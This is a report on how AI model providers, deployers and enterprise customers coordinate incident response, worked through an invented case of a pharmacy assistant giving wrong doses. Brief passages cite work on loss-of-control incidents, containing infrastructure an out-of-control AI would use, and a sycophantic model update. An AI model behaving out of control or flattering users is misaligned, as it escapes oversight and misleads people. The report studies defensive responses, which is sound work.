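No company is best on all seven criteria, and the right leader depends on how far the fault has spread. The following rule is this report's own judgment based on the comparison, and does not come from any law or published framework.

- If the fault appears in one application, the application deployer leads by default.
- If the same fault appears in several deployers' applications, the model provider leads.
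- If stopping the harm needs action by two companies and neither can direct the other, they form a unified command.
- Whoever leads, the enterprise customer may always stop its own use of the product.

The deployer leads by default because it has the fullest record of what the application did and can suspend the application without anyone's permission. Many faults also begin in the application itself. For example, an instruction in Claude Code made the assistant worse at programming while the underlying models were working normally. If providers led every response, their engineers would spend much of their time on faults in software they had never seen.

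Once a fault appears at several deployers, a shared cause becomes much more likely, and only the provider can see the whole pattern. The provider then decides which version of the model everyone should use, warns the deployers it has not heard from and sets the order in which its engineers help all the affected deployers. Each deployer still directs the work on its own product.

A unified command is needed when no single company can acceptably stop the harm by itself. The software company can usually do so by suspending the assistant. But a hospital may use a similar assistant to check prescriptions overnight, when no pharmacist is available to replace it. Switching it off would also cause harm, and the safest course might be for the provider to restore the old model while the software company adjusts the assistant to work with it. Neither can order the other to do its part, so they need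 one plan and a representative from each company who can commit to it. The company that would otherwise lead convenes the representatives and settles disagreements within limits the companies set beforehand.

A customer that uses its right to stop the assistant may remove a useful service, or end a fault before engineers have studied it. The customer is still the best judge, because it knows who depends on the service and who is at risk. Its decision affects only its own users, and engineers can study saved records or reproduce the fault elsewhere.

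The rule gives plausible answers for past incidents. Anthropic would have led the response to its 2025 server faults, which affected many deployers. FoloToy would have led the response involving its teddy bear, although OpenAI could still have suspended FoloToy's access. In the Drift theft, Salesloft, Salesforce and Google would have formed a unified command, because Salesloft and Salesforce had to revoke access together and Google controlled a third connection. But a rule can easily be made to fit incidents that have already happened, so a better test would be to give response teams the same simulated incidents with and without the rule and measure how long they take to stop the harm.

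### Four difficult cases

A small deployer may not be able to lead. In a company of six, one person could become as overloaded as the police duty officer in Manchester. A reasonable minimum is one person to lead and another to work on the fault, both available whenever customers use the product. If the deployer cannot supply them, it should arrange for a specialist firm or a large customer to convene the response. The deployer would keep control of its application, but it could authorise the substitute to suspend the assistant if nobody at the deployer answered the phone. The provider is a poor substitute because it may have thousands of deployers in the same position.

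A provider with thousands of customers has the opposite problem, because some of its deployers will always have similar complaints by coincidence. Two reports of wrong numbers should therefore not automatically put it in charge. The evidence is stronger if two unrelated deployers using the same model version can both reproduce the fault, or if one can and the provider's own tests show the same result. The provider must also look for matching faults across deployers. Sidhu and colleagues note that automated monitoring produces large numbers of alerts that people have to check, so a small deployer's report could easily wait in a queue. When a deployer reports serious harm, the provider should have to say by a fixed time whether it has seen the fault elsewhere.

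When the provider leads, it can send the same updates to a thousand companies, but it cannot hold a useful meeting with all of them. It can instead invite a few deployers to help set priorities, including at least one whose users face physical harm.

With an open-weight model, the rule works only when the fault is limited to a single application, where the deployer that runs the model is the obvious leader. If the same fault appears across many companies, the original developer cannot lead as a hosted model's provider would, because it neither sees nor controls their copies. An outside coordinator would be most valuable in this case. But if many deployers use the model through one hosting company, that host can see faults across its customers and change the version they use, so it should take the provider's place in the rule.

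The hardest case is when the provider may be to blame. A fault that appears across deployers is evidence against the provider's model, so the rule tends to put the provider in charge when it has the most to hide. This conflict of interest is hard to avoid because only the provider can repair a hosted model, but the companies can reduce it by limiting what the provider decides. The provider would direct the repair, while the deployers would test the restored model on their own products and decide when to resume service. The customers would count the people harmed, and someone outside the provider would keep the record of the response.

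Similarly, Mehta's working groups would be independent of the company that submitted a report, and AI developers' staff would step aside when they had a conflict of interest. The three companies may not have time to find independent experts during an incident, but they could choose a reviewer in advance. The deployer should not wait for the provider to accept blame. If the provider denies the fault or misses the deadline for an answer, the deployer can suspend the application or move it to another model it has already tested.

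### Transferring the lead

The facts that determine the leader may change during an incident, so the rule needs a procedure for transferring the lead. The company in charge should offer to hand over the lead when the fault turns out to be wider or narrower than expected, when its staff cannot continue, or when its conflict of interest becomes too serious. The other companies should be able to request a transfer for the same reasons. The terms below are also judgments, not an established standard.

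The transfer takes effect when a named person at the new company accepts it, and the old leader remains in charge until then. This prevents a gap in which each company thinks the other is leading. The new leader immediately gives all the companies its contact details and the time of the transfer. Accepting or giving up the lead should not count as an admission of fault, since the rule depends on how far the problem has spread, not on who caused it.

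Before accepting the lead, the new leader needs a short briefing on what the companies know and what they only suspect, what they have switched off or changed, where the evidence is, whom they have warned and which decisions are due next. Measures that protect people stay in place during the transfer. For example, if the software company has suspended the assistant, the provider leaves it suspended when taking over. The software company's staff remain available to explain their earlier decisions.

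The procedure must also cover a leader who does not act, as happened at Uvalde. The companies can name a second and third choice of leader and set a time limit, perhaps fifteen minutes when people are in danger. If the first company has not acknowledged the incident by then, the next one takes over without asking. It gains the authority to convene the other companies and maintain the plan, but it cannot operate systems it does not control.

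In the pharmacy case, the software company might take the lead at 10:00 and suspend the assistant. At 11:30 the provider finds the same fault in two other companies' products. After a briefing, a named manager at the provider accepts the lead at 11:45 and starts warning other deployers. The software company continues to direct work on its assistant, and the pharmacy chain continues to call patients. By evening the provider has restored the old model for everyone. The remaining work differs by product, so the provider returns the lead to each deployer. The software company then decides with the pharmacy chain when the assistant is safe to use again.

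## The first hours: declaring the incident, finding the fault and stopping the harm

Somebody has to notice the wrong doses and treat them as an incident before the software company can take the lead and suspend the assistant. In the pharmacy case, that will probably be a pharmacist who takes a call from a puzzled patient. What happens in the next few hours depends on whether that pharmacist knows whom to tell, and on what each company is allowed to do without waiting for the others.

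### From the first report to containment

The steps below follow the usual order in incident response guides. Those guides mostly describe a single organisation, so the division of steps among the three companies is a suggestion, not an established standard.

| Step | Who may take it | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receive the report and write down what happened | Whoever hears of the harm first, usually the customer's staff | Nobody's |
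| 2. Save evidence at risk of deletion | Each company, for the records it holds | Nobody's |
| 3. Set a severity level | The person on call at the company that received the report | Nobody's to set or raise it; all three companies' to lower it |
| 4. Declare the incident | Any of the three companies | Nobody's |
| 5. Alert the named contacts | The company that declared the incident | Nobody's |
| 6. Confirm the lead party | The company that the agreed rule points to, normally the deployer | A named manager there has to accept |
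| 7. Choose containment | The lead party proposes; each company acts on what it controls | Nobody's for stopping one's own use or application; every company involved for a joint change |

The order can change when people are in danger. If a patient might take a wrong dose in the next ten minutes, the pharmacy chain should switch the assistant off first and write the report afterwards.

Responders save evidence early because many systems automatically overwrite old logs. According to CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an investigator needs the time of each exchange, the full input and output, the system prompt, the model's version, the documents the application retrieved and any tools it used. The raw output matters most because a model will not generally give the same answer twice, so engineers may be unable to recreate a lost output.

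Some containment measures destroy evidence. For an assistant that remembers earlier conversations, CoSAI suggests resetting the memory and purging the conversation history, which could erase whatever led to the wrong answer. Its advice to copy evidence first makes sense for measures that delete records, but it should not delay suspending the pharmacy assistant, because turning off access does not normally erase anything.

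Alerts should go by phone and in writing to people the companies have named in advance, since a warning to a general inbox can go unread, as OpenAI's did in Australia. The first message can be short: what the assistant told the patient and when, which version was running, what the sender has already switched off, and when the next update will come. It should separate what staff have seen from what they suspect, so that a guess about the cause does not mislead all three companies.

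### Severity levels

Responders use the severity level to decide how much disruption to accept in stopping the harm. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts four levels from MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard for system safety, and links each to a required response. The last column applies them to the pharmacy case.

| Level | Meaning | Required response | Pharmacy example |
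|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | The failure compromises the whole process | Escalate immediately and halt automated processing | Patients are receiving dangerous doses |
| 2. Critical | Results are materially wrong or miss something significant | A person reviews results before anyone relies on them | Doses are wrong, but pharmacists see every answer before it goes out |
| 3. Marginal | Results are worse but usable | Check samples periodically | Answers are correct but confusingly worded |
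| 4. Negligible | The effect on operations is minimal | Handle automatically or defer | The assistant formats opening hours oddly |

Early in an incident nobody knows how many patients are affected, so the severity level should reflect the worst harm the evidence makes plausible. One report of a tenfold overdose is enough for level 1, even if it later turns out to be a typing error. CoSAI also asks responders to consider how far the fault could spread, whether regulators may be involved and how it affects patients or customers.

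The three companies may disagree in good faith about severity. A provider that sees slightly worse answers in one small application might rate a fault level 3 when the pharmacy chain rates it level 1. The most severe rating should stand until all three agree to lower it, because the company closest to the patients knows most about the harm.

Some events justify the top level before anyone is hurt. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) calls for immediate escalation if AI has assisted with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if a model's weights have been stolen or if a developer has lost control of a model. It has a separate test for near misses that reveal a weakness in other systems. The companies in the pharmacy case could agree on a similar list for their own product, such as any wrong dose of insulin or any adult dose recommended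 for a child.

### Acting before the others agree

Declaring an incident should be easy, because it brings people together and starts a shared record without admitting fault or committing anyone to a particular measure. If any of the three companies can declare an incident, a mistake by one overloaded person is less likely to delay everyone else, as one did in Manchester.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a similar arrangement in manufacturing. Any worker on Toyota's production line could pull an "Andon cord" to pause production. Amazon later gave customer service staff the authority to flag a product or pull it from distribution after reports of defects. The worker does not need to know the cause of the fault or outrank the person whose work stops.

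Someone must also have the authority to act at night. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a model begins giving unrelated answers between 1 and 2 a.m. An automatic limit on unsatisfactory responses cuts off all but a few essential users. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that there has been a hack, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader consults the response plan and shuts the model down without asking them. The pharmacy chain's night manager and the software company's on-call engineer would need the same kind of written permission for the systems they control.

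A stop button that many people can press will sometimes produce false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues warn that frequent alarms teach staff to ignore them, and that withdrawing a model needlessly harms its users. They suggest a low threshold for gentle measures, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for severe measures, such as shutdown. One credible report of a wrong dose could be enough to have a pharmacist check the assistant's dosing answers. Withdrawing the model from every deployer should require stronger evidence, such as the same fault at two unrelated companies.

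Providers have not always specified when they would take severe steps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses a framework that mentions rolling back a model and, as a last resort, removing it from the market. The reviewers wanted more detail on what would trigger a pause or removal. Without a defined trigger, an engineer who believes a rollback is necessary may have to persuade several managers before it can happen. *AI Security Priorities* lists clearly defined authority to take disruptive action as one condition for an effective response.

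### The replay test

Once the companies have limited the harm, they can look for the fault with a replay test, in which engineers send saved questions through the system again and change one part at a time. The two possible causes in the pharmacy case are the updated model and the application's material, meaning the software company's instructions and the documents its assistant retrieves. Testing the old and updated models with and without that material gives four conditions.

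Suppose the companies choose 200 saved questions about doses, run each one once under every condition and ask a pharmacist to mark the answers. When they leave out the application's material, they still give the model the patient's question, age, weight and medicine, because nobody could work out a dose without them. These are the invented results:

| | With the application's material | Without it |
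|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 wrong answer in 200 (0.5%) | 1 wrong answer in 200 (0.5%) |
| New model | 14 wrong answers in 200 (7%) | 2 wrong answers in 200 (1%) |

Without the application's material, the update adds one wrong answer, which could easily be chance. With the old model, the material adds none. If the two effects added up, the new model with the material would give about 2 wrong answers. It gives 14, so about 12 come from combining the update with the material, an effect statisticians call an interaction.

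The difference between 14 and 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. If each of the new model's 16 wrong answers had been equally likely to fall in either column, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 240 tries.

Each company could test its own part properly and miss the problem. The provider would normally test its models without the software company's private instructions, so it would see errors rise from 1 to 2 and report that the update was sound. The software company might check its instructions on the old model, for which it wrote them, and find that they made no difference. If it then compared the old and new models using its own material, it would see errors jump from 1 to 14 and blame the provider. The companies would still disagree about who was at fault, even though all of these results were accurate.

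The companies may also need each other to run the test. The software company has the instructions and documents, the provider may be the only one that can still run the old model, and the pharmacy chain has the pharmacists who can recognise a wrong dose. The companies therefore need to have rules for sharing patients' questions in place before an incident.

### Narrowing down the cause

The results identify the combination that causes the errors, but not the line or document responsible. Engineers can then run the new model with the instructions but no documents, and again with the documents but no instructions. If the instructions alone cause the errors, the engineers can remove one line at a time to find the source. In the pharmacy case, this might lead them to the line about the standard adult dose, which the new model follows too literally.

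In April 2026, Anthropic traced one of Claude Code's problems to an instruction in the system prompt to be less wordy. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had tested the instruction for several weeks without finding a problem. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

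An earlier fault in the same product arose from the interaction of several components. A change on March 26 should have cleared the assistant's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause, although it owned every component involved. Two companies that had to ask each other for access would probably have taken longer.

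Other research also suggests that an update's effects depend on the instructions given to the model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether a document answers a search query. It counts a regression when the old model agreed with a human judge and the new one does not. When version 3.5 replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, the regression rate was 4.8% with one set of instructions and 11.5% with another. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a business search product, Tursio, whose unchanged instructions passed every test on GPT-4-32k but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Neither study concerns medical advice, so their rates do not apply to the pharmacy, but they make it reasonable to suspect that the update interacted with the instructions.

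If engineers run a replay test only on the cases that patients complained about, the new model will look worse than it is, because those cases are its known failures. They should draw a random sample of dosing questions for the comparison and replay the complaints separately. The pharmacist marking the answers should not know which condition produced each one. Engineers also need to use the documents as they stood at the time, and to disconnect any tools so that a replayed question does not reorder a patient's medicine.

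Marking 800 answers at 30 seconds each would take one pharmacist almost seven hours, or four pharmacists less than two hours. The companies should protect patients without waiting for the results.

### Why the test needs repetition

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks among the likely ones at random. The same question about a dose can therefore get a correct answer one time and a wrong one the next, even if nobody has changed anything. Some models have a "temperature" setting that controls this randomness. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word.

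Even that does not guarantee identical answers. A provider's servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can slightly change the calculations for each request in it. Users cannot control which batch a request joins, so a calculation that is exactly repeatable for a given batch can still vary between runs (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats at temperature zero, compared with about 9% for a small Llama model.

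Most of these variations are harmless differences in wording. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the numerical variation is negligible when a word's probability is close to 0 or 1 and significant when it lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The risk is therefore greatest when more than one word has a substantial probability, such as "5" and "10" in a dose. Server problems can also cause intermittent faults. During its own in 2025, Anthropic found that the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

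To measure how much can be missed in a single run, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, changing only the model's name in the request. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its success rate rose or fell by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. Every comparison contained both kinds. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, for instance, the average score on following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but 8.3% of the questions became reliably worse. The average on 57 medicine questions fell by 3.2 points while the score on the whole knowledge test rose by 2.3.

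Across all the comparisons, Xu and Wu found 202 cases in which answers to a question had become reliably worse. When they took one random answer from each model, only 87 of those cases showed a change from right to wrong. The single answers also changed from right to wrong in 88 other cases that were not reliable regressions. The study covers one company's models and uses tests chosen to be difficult for them, so answers to ordinary questions may change less often.

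The pharmacy test can detect the jump from 1 to 14 because it adds up results from 200 questions, but it cannot show which of those questions are dangerous. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no single signal, including the model's own confidence, consistently predicts which cases an update will break. The companies therefore need to run important questions many times. If a question produces a wrong dose one time in ten, a single run has a 10% chance of revealing the error, twenty runs have about an 88% chance, and fifty runs have more than a 99% chance.

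Repetition matters again when the companies test a repair. If the repaired system gives no wrong answers in 200 tests, its true error rate could still be up to about 1.5%. At 1,000 dosing questions a day, that could mean 15 wrong doses a day.

### Options for containing the harm

The options below run roughly from narrowest to widest. The speeds are estimates for companies that prepared the necessary controls beforehand. An API key is the credential that lets an application use a provider's model.

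| Option | Who can carry it out | Speed | Reach | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable one feature | Deployer, or customer if it has a switch | Minutes | One function of one application | Patients lose that function; some questions may reach the model another way |
| Add a filter | Deployer or provider | Hours, including tests | Only the answers the filter recognises | Misses some wrong answers and blocks some correct ones |
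| Require human review | Customer, usually with the deployer's help | Minutes to hours, depending on staff | Every answer sent for review | Delays; tired reviewers miss errors |
| Roll back the model | Provider, or deployer if it can still select the old version | Minutes to days | One application or all of them | Loses improvements; may break products adapted to the new version |
| Suspend a key | Provider, or deployer for its own key | Minutes | Everything that uses the key | Stops harmless functions too |
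| Withdraw the model | Provider, or a cloud host on its own platform | Minutes to stop; much longer for users to recover | Every application that uses the model | Cuts off users who did not have the fault |

Much of this toolkit goes back to *Deployment corrections*, a paper published in September 2023 by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Most work on dangerous models concerned tests before release, so O'Brien and colleagues asked what a developer should do if those tests missed a danger. They grouped the possible measures into restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use a model, restricting its features, banning particular uses, and shutting it down. A developer can combine these, for example by giving a few approved users full access and filtering outputs for everyone else.

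The paper is mainly about catastrophic risks, such as help with designing a pathogen, so some of its measures suit deliberate misuse better than a malfunction. Blocking users would not help in the pharmacy case, because the patients asked innocent questions. Limiting questions per hour would slow the spread of wrong doses but not stop it. The paper also leaves out open-weight models, on which such restrictions are largely unenforceable.

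It distinguishes containment from remediation, which fixes the underlying problem and may take much longer. This distinction applies to both kinds of incident. Switching off the assistant only prevents further answers. Patients who already have a wrong dose remain in danger until the pharmacy chain reaches them, so phoning them is also part of containment.

Later work proposes more specific containment measures. CoSAI matches measures to the type of system. Responders can quarantine a document source if the assistant retrieves documents, or disable tools if it can act by itself. They can also add temporary safeguards, such as having a person check the model's work. *AI Security Priorities* divides measures by role, and adds that deployers can disable affected applications and providers can freeze further training. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) extends containment to the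 infrastructure that an out-of-control AI system would need in order to keep running.

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) started with an existing list of measures drawn from 13 published frameworks, then used a language model to classify the responses described in 6,893 incident records. They added categories for restricting a feature or system and for limiting where and how people use it. One of their examples is OpenAI disabling ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, after the country's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

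The study shows which responses reach the news, but it doesn't measure how well they work. Each record relies on a single news article, and such articles seldom cover internal repairs. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examines those repairs more directly. Rollback was a common remedy, but engineers used it in 15.2% of the incidents covered. They corrected a configuration in another 13.0%.

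### Choosing among the options

For the pharmacy assistant, disabling dosing advice is the best first measure if the software company can do it reliably. This removes the dangerous answers and lets patients keep asking about opening hours or deliveries. If the assistant cannot separate dosing questions from the rest, the software company should suspend it completely. A filter is a poor substitute because, although it could block any dose above the maximum in a standard reference, it would let through a dose that is normal for an adult but dangerous for a child.

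A rollback can stop the harm and keep the service running before anyone understands the fault. In 2025 Anthropic rolled back a change on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the suspected bug on that model. The invented replay results also support a rollback, since the old model made only one error with the application's material. The software company could instead rewrite its instructions for the new model, but it would have to test the new wording before any patient relied on it.

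OpenAI used both methods on its overly flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) dates the update to April 25, 2025, and the start of the rollback to April 28. Willison's *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025) reports that the company's first fix was a change to the system prompt. OpenAI could do this quickly because it ran both the model and ChatGPT.

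A deployer can gain some of that speed by pinning a model version, which means requesting a specific version instead of the newest. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning where providers allow it and rerunning tests after every update. A software company that chose to move to the new version could switch back by changing a setting, as long as the provider still offered the old one.

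Withdrawing a model can cause new faults in the applications that depend on it. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examines how open-source developers coped when providers shut down old models. Many applications stopped working, but in 14 of 180 confirmed cases the software hid the error behind an apology, an empty result or a demonstration mode. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Providers generally announce retirements in advance, so an emergency withdrawal could be worse. The software company should check what its assistant tells patients when the model does not respond.

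### When people depend on the service

Cutting off a service can hurt people who were using it safely. O'Brien and colleagues note that a shutdown could lead to loss of life in some industries. They contrast this with two early chatbots that few other products relied on. Microsoft withdrew Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days. They fear that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as more businesses depend on them.

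They recommend that developers and customers agree on fallbacks for safety-critical uses. A fallback might be an older model, conventional software or a human operator. The provider should also know which customers to call first, since a hospital needs more warning than a company that uses the model to summarise meetings.

Another option is to cut off most users but keep the service running for a list of essential ones. This works when the danger comes from people misusing the model, but when the model itself is faulty, essential users need a safe replacement more than they need continued access. In the paper's night-time scenario, essential users kept getting unrelated answers to about 15% of their requests. If the provider suspended the new model for everyone except hospitals, only hospital patients would still be exposed to it.

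Before they decide, the companies can estimate the harm from leaving the assistant running and from suspending it. Suppose the assistant receives 600 messages overnight, 100 of them about doses. At the error rate in the replay test, about seven patients would get a wrong dose by morning. Two pharmacists on call could not answer 600 messages, but they could probably handle 100. The software company should therefore disable dosing advice and send those questions to the pharmacists, most urgent first. If it had to suspend the whole assistant, the pharmacy chain would need to replace it with a phone number immediately, so that a patient who had already taken the wrong dose could reach a person.

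## Sharing evidence, informing the public and reviewing the response

When the software company disables dosing advice, some patients already have a wrong dose at home. To find them, the pharmacy chain needs to know which answers were wrong. The software company and the model provider need those answers to find the fault. All three must therefore be able to match their records of the same conversation.

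### The minimum shared record

The table adapts the log fields that CoSAI recommends to a response by three companies. The example is invented.

| Item | Who normally holds it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Each company | 09:14:07 on December 1, in Coordinated Universal Time |
| Common identifier | The deployer creates it; all three store it | A random code, with no patient details |
| Model version | Provider and deployer | The exact dated version, not "latest" |
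| Instructions | Deployer | Version 38 of the system prompt |
| Input | Deployer | The patient's question, age and weight |
| Output | Deployer | The model's raw answer and the answer the patient saw |
| Retrieved documents | Deployer | The dosing leaflet as it stood that morning |
| Tool calls | Deployer | The assistant looked up the patient's record and ordered nothing |

The common identifier lets the companies match their other records to the same exchange. The software company could create a code for each message, send it to the provider with the request and store it beside the patient's record at the pharmacy chain. A pharmacist who hears a complaint could then read out the code, and engineers at both suppliers could find the exchange within minutes. Without the code, the engineers would have to search by time and wording, which is slow if thousands of patients asked similar questions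 that day.

CoSAI's full list also includes response times, the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and confidence scores. These help detect an attack or an overloaded server, but they add little to an investigation of one wrong dose. The companies can leave them out of the first exchange and ask for them later.

### What the provider still has

Model providers delete most customer content quickly. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives 30 days as the standard limit for keeping API inputs and outputs. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Its Responses API also saves responses for at least 30 days unless the deployer turns this off, while its Chat Completions API normally saves none. Two deployers of the same OpenAI model may therefore have different evidence to recover.

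If a patient complains five weeks after a wrong answer, the provider will probably have deleted its copy. OpenAI may keep logs longer when this is reasonably necessary to protect a third party from harm, but it is not obliged to. Anthropic's exceptions cover legal requirements, enforcement of its usage policy and separate agreements with a customer. In the first hour, the software company should therefore ask its provider to preserve the relevant records and reply in writing.

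Some deployers arrange for the provider to keep no content. OpenAI calls this Zero Data Retention and approves customers for it individually. OpenAI's other option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, keeps content out of the monitoring logs but still lets a deployer save responses through other features. Anthropic also offers zero retention to approved customers, but it keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which are automated checks for misuse. Those results would rarely help in the pharmacy case because the patients asked innocent questions.

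Both providers changed their arrangements for their most capable models in 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* says that from June 9 the company required 30 days' data retention on every platform that offered these models. Anthropic softened this requirement in September with a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) says Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, and promises zero retention on two models until the system is ready. On November 23, Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

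OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns of misuse across related conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or, in an option then under development, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI staff see only the category and severity of an alert. The customer sees the full alert and may share the content for an investigation. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models after written notice.

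Under these arrangements the "customer" is the company that contracts with the provider, so in the pharmacy case the software company would hold the evidence. The provider would have no example to study until the software company sent one. If the software company also kept no log, the only copy of a wrong answer might be a screenshot on a patient's phone. OpenAI makes its customers responsible for choosing retention periods that comply with data protection law, so a deployer cannot assume that the provider has chosen a sensible period for it.

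Other logs have misleading names. OpenAI's audit logs record changes to users, API keys and settings, and remain available under zero retention, but OpenAI keeps them separate from prompts and answers. Investigators could use them to find out who changed a project's settings on the morning of the incident, but not what the assistant told a patient. OpenAI's compliance platform for enterprise customers keeps its logs for 30 days, and OpenAI advises customers who need them for longer to download them continuously.

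### Why companies hold back evidence

A patient's question about medicine is health data, which European law protects more strictly than most personal data. The pharmacy chain can replace names with case numbers and keep the list that links the two. This reduces the risk but doesn't make the records anonymous, because a rare disease and an exact age may still identify someone. Removing such details can ruin the evidence. If the chain deletes a child's age and weight, engineers can't test whether the model failed to use them. The chain could instead let named engineers read the full records on its own system without copying them, provided its data protection agreements allow it.

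The software company and the model provider can run a replay test without sharing trade secrets. The software company may not want to give its instructions to a provider that could build a rival assistant, and the provider may not want to explain how it trained the update. If the provider keeps the old model version available, the software company can send the saved questions to both versions from its own account, and the two companies can exchange only the results. The results show which combination of model version and instructions fails, but the provider's engineers may need to see the instructions to learn why. An outside expert who promises confidentiality to both companies could examine them, but each company would then have to trust a conclusion it cannot fully check.

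A deployer's right to audit its provider is a poor substitute for the provider sharing evidence. OpenAI's data processing addendum allows a customer one audit or inspection a year, at the customer's expense and only to check how OpenAI handles personal data. It also treats the results as OpenAI's confidential information.

Legal privilege lets a company withhold certain communications with its lawyers, and a related US rule covers material it prepares because it expects litigation. Neither rule protects the underlying facts. In 2020 a US federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on its data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. Companies that send every investigation through lawyers may slow their engineers down and still have to disclose the report.

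A better arrangement is to keep two records. Engineers share a factual log of what happened and what they did, while each company's lawyers separately analyse who may be liable. Target separated the two kinds of work after its 2013 data breach, and a court largely upheld its claim of privilege over the lawyers' work. Patients who sue may still obtain the factual log. Companies can sometimes share privileged analysis under a common-interest agreement, but a provider and a deployer that may sue each other would struggle to show that their legal interests match.

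Fear of admitting fault affects what the companies tell each other, even in the first phone call. They can agree that reports and requests for help are not admissions, and staff can record what they observed without giving opinions about blame. "The assistant recommended 50 mg at 09:14" is more useful to an engineer than "our update caused an overdose", and safer if the cause turns out to be different. But this agreement does not bind patients, who can still use the facts in court. Many liability insurance policies also forbid admitting liability without the insurer's consent, so each company should find out in advance what its insurer lets staff write.

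### What cybersecurity schemes offer

Security teams at rival companies have shared sensitive information with each other for decades. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, sets out how AI developers, suppliers and users can voluntarily report attacks and flaws, and includes checklists of what to report. The reports go to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a CISA unit that works with companies and can warn others at risk.

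The playbook uses the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely recipients may share information. Recipients may not share red information with anyone else. They may share amber information with people who need to know it in their own organisation and its clients, or only in their own organisation if the sender adds "strict". They may share green information within a wider community and "clear" information with anyone.

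In the pharmacy case, OpenAI's standard confidentiality clause would stop the software company from passing the provider's explanation to the pharmacy chain without permission. An amber label on the message could serve as that permission, if the companies had agreed beforehand that it would.

The playbook also relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It shields companies from some lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats, and sharing that information with the government does not waive privilege or trade secret protection. But the Act only covers threats that involve an unauthorised attempt to harm an information system or the data on it, so it would almost certainly not cover a wrong dose caused by a faulty update.

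Even for attacks, the scheme now has only temporary legal protections and fewer people to run it. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November that a stopgap measure kept the protections in force only until December 11, 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries wanted Congress to extend them through 2035. The unit that receives the reports went from more than 100 support contractors at one firm to 10 in July 2025, when the government failed to renew a contract in time, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA as a whole had lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), although its acting director planned to hire more than 300 people. The checklists remain useful, but a company should not count on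 quick help.

Guidance from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, is closer to the three-company problem. Its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) covers flaws that affect several suppliers at once. It distinguishes "upstream" vendors, which supply a component, from "downstream" vendors, which build it into a product. The model provider is upstream of the software company here. Cybil Portal's *FIRST* lists the project as finished in July 2020, with version 1.1 as its result, so the guidelines predate the current AI supply chain.

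FIRST advises vendors to set up channels with upstream and downstream companies before they need them, to name a dedicated contact as well as a general email address, and to acknowledge every message. OpenAI's warning to Services Australia might have taken effect sooner under the last two recommendations, because someone would have noticed the missing acknowledgement. If several coordinators are involved, FIRST recommends choosing one as the lead.

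| Feature | For harmful outputs | For security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated contacts and acknowledgements | Useful | Useful |
| Traffic-light labels | Useful | Useful |
| One lead coordinator | Useful when the fault crosses several providers' models | Useful |
| Repairs without unrelated changes | Useful, since another change could hide or cause errors | Useful |
| Quick adoption of the supplier's new version | Risky until the deployer has tested it | Usually right |
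| Embargo, a period of agreed secrecy | Rarely justified | Often needed until a fix exists |
| Public catalogue numbers and standard severity scores | Little use without an exploitable weakness | Useful |
| Protection under the 2015 US law | Almost certainly unavailable | Available while the law is in force |

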